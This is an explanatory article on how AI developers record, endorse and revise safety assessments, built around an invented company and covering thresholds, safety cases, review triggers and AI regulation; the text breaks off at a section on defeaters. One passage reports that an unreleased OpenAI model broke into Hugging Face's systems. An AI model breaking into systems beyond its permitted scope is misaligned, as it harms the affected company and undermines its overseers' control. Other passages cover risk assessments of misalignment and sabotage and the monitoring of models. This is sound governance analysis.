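# How organisations revise jointly endorsed safety assessments in light of new evidence

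## What is a jointly endorsed safety assessment, and what counts as revising one?

A safety assessment is a conclusion that an organisation records and issues in its own name about how dangerous a system is and whether its use is acceptable. For example, an invented AI company called Larkfield has a new model, L2, that writes and runs software. Its managers worry most that somebody with no hacking skill will use L2 to break into a well-defended computer network. In March Larkfield publishes a report, signed by the chief executive and the head of safety, in which it rates this risk as "low". The company puts L2 on sale because of that rating.

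Six months later, new tests go badly. Larkfield can then change the rating, its reasons for the rating, the standard it measured L2 against, or what it does with L2. These are different acts, though people call all of them "revising the assessment", and someone who reads only the last line of the report will notice only a change in the rating.

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have worked with formal safety conclusions for decades. In AI the practice is only a few years old, and accounts of it constantly mention four organisations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk since September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), took effect in July 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was rewriting by August 2026, according to *OpenAI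 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini, adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first policy, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0. METR, an outside evaluation group, tests models for dangerous abilities and compares the developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It is also one of four groups in OpenAI's programme for outside assessment of its models, safeguards and monitoring, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out in November 2026.

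### From test results to a rating

Before testing L2, Larkfield wrote down a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger protections become necessary. A model crosses Larkfield's threshold if untrained volunteers can use it to break into at least six of thirty practice networks. In March, volunteers using L2 broke into one. Larkfield then made a determination that L2 had not crossed the threshold. A determination is a developer's official finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

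Few real thresholds are simple counts. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but it treats them as indications and judges all the evidence before deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. It has two thresholds for each danger it tracks, which its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports the first model to reach a Critical threshold, which was Astra, on cybersecurity. Anthropic has found its own thresholds harder to apply than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and Anthropic concluded that it could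 no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone didn't give it a strong argument that the risk was high.

Safeguards are the measures that should prevent harm from a system, such as filters, monitoring and security. L2 has a crude filter that catches half of all requests for help with a break-in. Residual risk is what remains after one counts the safeguards, or in the words of Anthropic, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Larkfield's analysts put a number on it. They expect sixty unskilled people a year to try. Half get past the filter, and L2 carries one in thirty of those through to the end:

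60 × 1/2 × 1/30 = 1 successful break-in a year

On Larkfield's scale, fewer than two a year is "low" and two to twenty is "moderate".

Few real assessments allow such sums. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users, through eight numbered claims worded in graded terms. For example, Anthropic considers severe misalignment that pervades a model without anyone knowing "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report then gives an overall assessment. Such assessments can be very short. Six months earlier, Anthropic ended the summary of its report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 with "Very low but not negligible".

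A safety case connects the test results to the verdict. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Larkfield's claim is that L2, sold through the company's website with the filter on, will lead to fewer than two break-ins a year.

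The stated use is part of that claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, ties the argument to "a given operational context", as does the definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, adopt from older safety-critical industries. If Larkfield let customers download L2 and run it without the filter, the March case would lapse, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. OpenAI's rule is to reassess a model when a change, such as the release of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), means the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Not all developers claim to have reached the standard of a full safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called an "aspirational north star" in September 2026.

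### Whose conclusion it is

Endorsement is the formal act, whether a signature, a vote or an approval, that makes a conclusion the organisation's own. Until March, "low" was the opinion of the eleven analysts who drafted the report. The two signatures then made it Larkfield's conclusion.

The number of people who endorse a safety assessment varies between companies, and "jointly" can overstate it. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. The board and a separate oversight trust are told afterwards. Their approval is needed only if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations,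 and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person may act without the group, so there may be only one endorser, though the board can reverse the decision. Neither company puts the conclusion to a staff vote. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which internal councils review and approve, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

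The official position can therefore differ from the opinions of the people who endorsed it, who may think the risk is higher or lower. In May one of Larkfield's analysts gives L2 better software tools, tries it on the practice networks and shows her colleagues the results. By June eight of the eleven think the risk is moderate, but Larkfield's position is still "low" because no one has signed a new assessment. This need not be dishonest, since the results are only a few weeks old and the company may want to repeat the test with proper volunteers before it tells its customers anything.

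Suppose instead that all eleven analysts still think "low" is right, but Larkfield's insurer wants a wider margin for error, and the two executives sign a report with the rating "moderate" to keep their insurance cover. The official position has changed, but the analysts have not changed their minds, and quite possibly neither have the executives. A position can also remain in place after all the analysts and executives who held it have left, if nobody reopens the file.

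So the question of whether Larkfield "still believes" the risk is low has two answers, one recorded in the company's files and one that would require a survey of the staff. Some of the staff's views may reach the people in charge. At Anthropic, the two officials who approve a Risk Report receive the staff's criticisms with the draft and pass them on to the board, but the criticisms change the conclusion only if those officials decide they should. Philosophers disagree about whether the answer in the files is a belief. On Margaret Gilbert's account, it would depend on a joint commitment, which several people make together and none can cancel alone.

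### Four kinds of revision

In September Larkfield repeats the volunteer trial with the better tools, and this time the volunteers get into ten of the thirty networks. L2 itself has not changed. OpenAI allows for surprises of this sort by treating any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw those abilities out. With the old filter, Larkfield's sum is now

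60 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 10 successful break-ins a year

The simplest response is to change the conclusion. Ten a year is "moderate" on the company's own scale, so the executives sign a new report with that rating, and anyone who compares the two conclusions can see the change. Anthropic made this kind of change in August 2026, when it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

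Larkfield might instead keep the conclusion and change the reasons for it. Suppose its engineers build a better filter that lets through only one request in twenty, which brings the result back to its original value (60 × 1/20 × 1/3 = 1). Both reports conclude that the risk is "low", but in March this was because L2 was bad at breaking into networks, and in September it is because the filter stops most people from getting L2's help. The determination behind the rating has reversed, since ten networks is more than six. A cleverer set of tools could have undermined the March argument, whereas the September argument could fail if someone finds a trick that fools the filter or if nobody maintains it. In April 2025, OpenAI described a similar shift across its whole range of models. The models' own limitations had previously given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked,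 but it now expected to need "safeguards we can rely on".

Alternatively, the company leaves the test results alone and changes the threshold. Its managers decide to count a break-in only if L2 completes it without a person guiding each step. Only one of the ten September successes qualifies, so L2 has still not crossed the threshold. If the analysts count harm in the same way, their estimate returns to one break-in a year. The official wording is the same as in March, but its meaning has changed. There may be a good reason for this. Volunteers with an ordinary textbook might do just as well in the guided runs, which would then reveal little about L2. The company may also be trying to avoid an unwelcome finding. Outsiders can judge better if Larkfield publishes the September results under both definitions.

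Redefining the scale would work as well. If "low" came to mean fewer than twelve break-ins a year, ten would be low. Developers rewrite their standards fairly often. Anthropic revised at least one threshold in each of April, May and July 2026, and OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium" in 2025, saying they had played no part in how it carried out the work.

The last possibility is that Larkfield leaves the March report unchanged but acts differently. It might stop selling L2 to new customers until January, withdraw the model, or have two engineers read the logs every day. Outsiders would find such a step hard to interpret. The executives may think "low" is probably right and want a margin of safety while they repeat the trial, or they may have stopped believing it and prefer not to say so. Anthropic has sometimes been open about acting out of caution. When it could not tell whether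 a model had passed a threshold, it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy update log a determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability, but it still published an extra report on sabotage risk because confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder. Nobody can work out a model's rating from a pause alone, and this includes Anthropic's halt to the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) covers in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

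These changes overlap in practice. Installing a better filter is a change of action, and it also supplies a new reason for "low". Which revision Larkfield has made depends on what it has put on record. If it installs the filter but leaves the March report alone, its published reasons are out of date even though its rating is, by its own arithmetic, correct. If it reviews the September results properly and signs the old report again unchanged, it hasn't revised the assessment, though it has done more than a company that never reviewed the results.

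Rating a different system does not revise the old rating either. If Larkfield finishes a model called L3 in December and rates it "moderate", L2 is still exactly as dangerous as it was in November. This is easy to miss when a developer issues one periodic assessment for everything it runs. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly available models and some internal ones as of a given date, so the overall level can rise because of new evidence about an old model or because the company has built a new one. A determination can also concern models that don't exist yet. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had found its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research to be met, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet that threshold.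 Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both findings can be true.

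## How do AI developers reach and record a safety conclusion?

Real AI developers divide the work much as Larkfield does, with specialists drafting a conclusion and a few senior people making it official. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ mainly in who can stop those senior people and how much of the paperwork anyone else can read.

### Anthropic

Under its first policy, Anthropic had its board approve the tests for dangerous abilities in advance. It stopped doing this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Since February 2026, it has recorded its conclusions in Risk Reports, which it aims to publish every three to six months.

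Anthropic's own experts on each danger assess the risk and write the draft. They describe what the models can do and how they behave, which safeguards the company uses and how well they work, how much risk remains, and whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An overall rating follows, along with a judgement on whether the models' benefits justify the risk. A rating of "low" is therefore only part of the conclusion, and Anthropic could in principle publish a high rating and carry on.

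Colleagues then check the report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may rewrite the report in response, but they don't have to. The decision-makers also see the comments, including any objections the drafters ignored.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide on both the assessment and plans to develop or release models. The policy has no rule for cases where they disagree. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets its wording and receives reports of violations. One person therefore helps set the standard, interprets it and helps reach the finding. As checks on this, the board must approve any change to the policy, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

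Anthropic's board and the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision after it is made. The trust is an independent oversight body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The conclusion already stands by then, although the trust can ask for an external review.

The order changes only when Anthropic relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. Take Larkfield's September estimate, before it improved the filter, of ten successful break-ins a year through L2. Suppose a rival sells a similar model, and eight of the ten intruders would simply use that one if L2 disappeared. The number of break-ins that L2 adds to the world is then

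10 − 8 = 2 a year

If Larkfield used this argument to keep L2 on sale, intruders would still use it for ten break-ins a year, and the rival could defend its own model in the same way. If every developer reasoned like this, each could truthfully call its own contribution small while the total stayed high.

When such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and defends its decision partly on marginal grounds, the drafters must also compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument's role was "major".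 Presumably the Responsible Scaling Officer does, since that officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation. If so, one of the two people who could otherwise make the decision without further approval also decides whether that approval is needed.

Anthropic gives readers inside and outside the company different versions of the report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the full text. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information was important to the assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The public version can omit more, such as trade secrets, private information and details that could help someone cause harm, but Anthropic must disclose each omission and aims to give a brief reason. It expects the employees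 who receive the full text to be in a position to object if the public version omits so much that an outsider couldn't judge whether the conclusion was right.

Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports. It publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests and their results, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two reports, it has to explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

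### OpenAI

OpenAI splits the evidence between a Capabilities Report, which covers what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers what would stop people, or the model itself, from using those abilities to cause severe harm. When OpenAI adopted the two reports in April 2025, it noted their similarity to a pair Anthropic had introduced six months earlier. Anthropic has since moved to Risk Reports.

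The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive". This can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities, or laboratory studies by outside biologists, which take far longer than an automated test.

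If the model has crossed a threshold, the group turns to the Safeguards Report. Its drafters list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to particular safeguards, give evidence of how well these work, and assess the remaining risk. They also note any limits to their information. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of use. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands for further action as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

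The company's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A "recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group" might therefore be the view of all its members, most of them, or the chair alone. Because the group advises the same leadership that decides whether to renew its members, it is in a weaker position than a body whose members the chief executive can't replace, though this doesn't show that anyone has softened a recommendation.

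The group also cannot delay the leadership's decision. OpenAI says it has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review any decision and demand information, and the board can order a different course. OpenAI's board never has to approve a decision in advance, whereas Anthropic's board must do so when the marginal argument plays a major role. Anthropic's directors can presumably also overrule its executives, as boards ordinarily can.

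OpenAI records the reports that go to the group, along with the group's decision and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. For major releases, OpenAI publishes an account of the tests, its reasons for releasing the model and, above the High threshold, a description of the safeguards. It may redact or summarise what it publishes. It has not specifically promised to publish the group's recommendation, so if the chief executive overruled the group, an employee who asked might find out well before customers did.

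It is less clear who writes the two reports, as OpenAI's framework does not assign them to a named team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It applies alongside the first and explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under these rules, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification, as do outside experts where they are available. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details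 of who decides on a release.

The two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. Readers therefore need to know which framework OpenAI used when it found a risk "acceptable".

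OpenAI may also record that it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and with advice from experts. It tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI had said in May that when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI replaced its August conclusion with a finding that Astra did meet the threshold.

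The decision rules in OpenAI's April 2025 framework still seem to be in force, although much of the security practice around them has changed. When it published the rules, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it did not do so in time. In August 2026, after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used milder wording, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as release. Two weeks later, the company was still using the old thresholds to classify Astra. At the end of September, OpenAI wanted structured safety documents before any frontier training run that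 uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) could continue, but it was still working on a framework for them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards, from closed-off research environments to public release.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one to give warning before a model reaches it. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company gave three examples of councils that approve the response plan after an alert: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so one council's approval may be enough.

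If a model reaches the level itself, staff write a safety case for it, and Google DeepMind makes the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal uses of models for advanced AI research. It publishes test results in model cards, its equivalent of system cards, and has issued separate reports on the framework's tests for some models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

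Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind gives the formal decision to committees. This makes its conclusions look more like joint ones, but outsiders can't easily tell how many people have to agree, because the framework contains no voting rule for the committees. Anthropic and OpenAI at least identify the officials who are accountable for the decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
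|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff experts on each danger | Staff; the framework names no team | Staff who test the model and prepare the response plan or safety case |
| Who advises | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts | Internal and external experts, as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if the marginal argument plays a major role | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | One or more internal councils |
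| What the public gets | Risk Report, with each redaction disclosed | Test results and reasons for release, possibly redacted or summarised | Model cards and, for some models, a separate report |

### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

These procedures give the drafters no method for combining many people's opinions into one finding. Anthropic had to do this for its February 2026 determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research ability. It had earlier described the lower of its two thresholds in this area as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic also surveyed sixteen staff members, because people who used the model every day might notice things the tests missed.

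Eleven of the sixteen respondents chose "unlikely", meaning a chance of less than 50%. Anthropic followed up with the five who gave other answers, then published a statement that none of the respondents thought the model met the threshold. METR later found that one of the five had never answered the question directly. The evidence therefore supported a statement about fifteen people at most. The sixteenth person's missing answer had been treated as a "no" at some point between the follow-up conversation and publication.

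A single exception makes "none" false, even though one missing answer out of sixteen makes little numerical difference. Readers are also likely to take "none" to mean that the question was easy, when nearly a third of the respondents had at first declined to call the threshold unlikely.

METR also objected to the survey's design, starting with the answer options. A person who saw a 2% chance that the model had met the threshold and a person who saw a 45% chance would both tick "unlikely". If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have accurately reported that nobody thought the threshold was met. Since October 2024 Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, and a count of people who put the chance below 50% can't show that.

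METR also objected that Anthropic followed up selectively. It is reasonable to go back to people whose answers look odd, since some of them will have misread the question, but people who gave the expected answer may have misread it too. Suppose Larkfield surveys twenty people, of whom ten think L2 has crossed a threshold and ten think it hasn't, and one person on each side ticks the wrong box. The errors cancel out, so the first count is ten to ten. Larkfield then goes back only to those who answered "yes". The person who ticked "yes" by mistake corrects it, but nobody speaks to the person who ticked "no" by mistake, so the final count is nine "yes" to eleven "no", which is less accurate than the first even though everyone has been honest.

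Follow-up questions may also push employees towards one answer. If the company contacts employees again when they say "maybe" but not when they say "unlikely", they can guess which answer would end the conversation. No one has shown that this pressure affected the Opus 4.6 survey, but the survey still can't provide sixteen independent opinions, because five respondents gave their final answers under different conditions from the other eleven.

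METR also criticised the survey's framing. Framing matters here because a capability threshold both describes what a model can do and triggers stronger protections. Staff who know what would follow from a "yes" may hesitate to give one, even if they would readily describe the research tasks the model had done for them that week.

In Anthropic's defence, the threshold was hard to apply, and some of the five may well have misunderstood it. When Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A conversation can clear up such confusion better than a form can. The survey was also only one piece of evidence, and its respondents had no vote on the determination. But their views reached the public as a single word, and by then most of what made their answers informative had been lost.

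Anthropic could have run a better survey with little extra effort. It could have asked each of the sixteen people for a probability, put the same follow-up questions to all of them, and published the spread of answers, noting anyone who hadn't given one. A result such as "Fifteen answers, from 2% to 45%, and one person undecided" (an invented example) is barely longer than "none", and would show readers how close to the threshold the staff thought the model was.

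## What is supposed to reopen a recorded conclusion?

A signed conclusion remains the organisation's position until somebody reopens it. A review trigger is an event or date that obliges an organisation to look at a conclusion again. Larkfield rated L2's risk "low" in March, and one of its analysts got worrying results in May. The wording of Larkfield's triggers determines whether it had to do anything about those results before September.

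### Triggers in the developers' own policies

Anthropic relies mainly on a schedule, with a Risk Report due every three to six months. The evidence in each report can be up to 30 days old on publication. Anthropic used to tie its full assessments to the models' progress as well. From October 2024, it repeated them after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. The six-month interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing.

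Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of every model it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it must publish within 30 days of that determination, which may come some time after staff begin using the model.

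Both rules compare a new model with older ones. If Larkfield had adopted them, its analyst's results in May would not have triggered either rule, because they concerned L2, which the company had already analysed, and not a new, riskier model. Larkfield could have published a correction at once, but the rules, read literally, would also have let it wait for the next scheduled report in September.

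In that report, Anthropic would have to reconsider any internal use of powerful models that began between reports, describe notable changes in its safeguards, explain what those changes mean for the overall risk, and acknowledge missed goals in its published safety plan. It would not have to say whether its previous overall rating was right. Readers may have to compare the two reports to work out whether "low" was already wrong in March or became wrong later.

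OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its updated framework included an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges", which would have covered the May results. The announcement gave no deadline for reassessment and no threshold for how much evidence would be enough. The company's later legal framework is more specific. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI will update its report to the regulator if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. It may also run quicker tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

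Google DeepMind has kept more discretion over updates. It says that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which means watching a model after release. The word "may" allows the company to decline to update them even if monitoring shows a need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this statement, welcomes it but asks for more detail about what would make an update necessary.

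In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing is also below the corresponding capability level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, points out a difficulty with this assumption. Some of the abilities that would undermine a finding of safety, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to improve them between tests. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

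### Legal duties to reconsider and to report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, contains the most detailed legal trigger. A developer that has signed the code must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined".

The code gives five examples of such grounds. The developer must list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and the first ground is that one of them occurs. The second is a material change in the model's abilities, behaviour or tools, and the third is a material change in how people use it. The fourth is a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company. The fifth is a development that casts doubt on the original assessment,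 such as a much better method of testing. Larkfield's results in May would be an example of the fifth, since the analyst had found a better way to draw out what L2 could already do.

To update the document, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that still apply. If it can no longer conclude that the risks are acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before it proceeds. When the developer has changed the model deliberately, it must finish all this before the changed version goes on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which is open to dispute.

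The code also requires an update every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions. One applies if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what it has the means to do) have not changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, and requires only that they haven't "materially" changed. If a model became more deceptive but no more capable, the code's exception would no longer apply, while OpenAI's still could. However, the general rule might still oblige OpenAI to update its report because of the change.

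Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or a recall.

The code treats incident reporting as a separate duty. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods begin when the developer learns of the model's involvement. It must then send follow-up reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.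 Since a serious incident is also one of the five grounds for an update, the same event can require a developer to report to the regulator and to check whether its own conclusion still holds.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release or modify a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The office must also set up a way to receive risk assessments, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers must review their safety frameworks every year, but a framework contains the rules for judging models, so a company can review it without reopening a finding about any particular model.

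New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Large developers will also have to publish safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the New York law, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act partly to the frameworks AI companies had written for themselves.

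| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | Reassess the overall risk |
| Anthropic's policy | A new model well beyond those already analysed | Analyse the new model; the older conclusion can stand |
| OpenAI's 2025 commitment | New evidence | Reassess the safeguards, with no stated deadline |
| EU code | Reasonable grounds to think the justification has failed | Reconsider the conclusion through a new assessment |
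| EU code | A serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, and consider whether the justification has failed |
| SB 53 | Release or modification of a frontier model | Publish the results of risk assessments |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours |

### Dynamic safety cases

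Most of these triggers work only if somebody notices that new information bears on a conclusion signed months earlier. Engineers have tried to make that connection in advance with dynamic safety cases, which link each claim in the argument to measurements that staff keep taking while the system is in use.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why safety cases for AI need revisiting more than those for older technologies. Once engineers have checked a conventional machine against its specification, its safety case changes little until the design changes. AI developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools, and they often discover what a model can do only after they have built it. A company whose product runs on somebody else's model may not know when that model changes.

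Larkfield's September argument can serve as a small example. The top claim is that L2 will lead to fewer than two break-ins a year. It rests on three other claims: that about sixty unskilled people a year will try, that the new filter lets through one request in twenty, and that L2 carries one in three of those through to the end. The engineers decide to keep checking the filter. Every week they send it 200 disguised requests for help with a break-in and count how many get past. If p is the proportion that gets through, the rating remains "low" as long as

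60 × p × 1/3 < 2, or p < 1/10

Larkfield sets the alarm at 7%, so that it has some warning before the rating itself fails. One week in November, 30 of the 200 requests get through, which is 15%:

60 × 0.15 × 1/3 = 3 successful break-ins a year

The alarm marks both the claim about the filter and the top claim for review, since three a year is "moderate". The claim about L2's ability doesn't depend on the filter, so it needs no new trial. The estimate of sixty attempts probably doesn't need one either, unless people have heard that the filter is easy to fool.

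UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. It distinguishes leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, which count accidents and failures after they happen. The weekly filter check is a leading indicator. Larkfield could also count actual break-ins, but these would show that the filter had failed only after there were victims.

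Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a way to adjust confidence in a claim automatically. They tried it in a driving simulator, on software that recognises traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method divides opinion about the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds 2 to the total number of observations so that small samples leave more uncertainty than large ones:

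belief = 2,334 / 2,442 = 95.6%

disbelief = 106 / 2,442 = 4.3%

uncertainty = 2 / 2,442 = 0.1%

The researchers then increased the uncertainty because they couldn't be sure how good the test data were. During the simulated drive, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the software missed at least half the nearby cones in a video frame, and it reported its results in batches of ten frames.

Suppose that three of the ten frames in a batch are violations. Adding seven successes and three failures to the original counts would give a belief of 2,341 / 2,452, or 95.5%, which is almost unchanged. Herd and Heinemann therefore apply a penalty after pooling the evidence, shifting some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. Failures then reduce confidence immediately, and good results restore it slowly. In one simulated scene, where some cones were probably hiding others, belief in the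 claim dropped when the software missed several cones, then rose slowly. Both belief and uncertainty ended lower than they had started.

This deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a probability. Herd and Heinemann justify it by arguing that a violation calls for prompt action, while a period without one is only weak evidence of safety. The resulting figure is probably more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

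The researchers admit several limits. The method depends on accurate data from use and on well-chosen alarm levels, which may take a lot of tuning. Constant monitoring needs computing power. The calculation also treats each batch of frames as independent of the last, although one badly lit stretch of road could spoil several in a row. To keep operators from repeatedly reversing their decisions, the researchers suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists.

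The simulator also had a record of where every cone was, which no real road provides. AI developers face a worse version of this problem, because a harmful request that a user has disguised well enough to get past the filter also looks ordinary in the logs. Larkfield's engineers avoid this by writing the harmful requests themselves, but their check then tests the filter only against tricks they have thought of.

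### Defeaters

Some doubts about a safety case come from an argument or a news story, and monitoring never detects them. A defeater is a reason or finding that, if correct, undermines a step in the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

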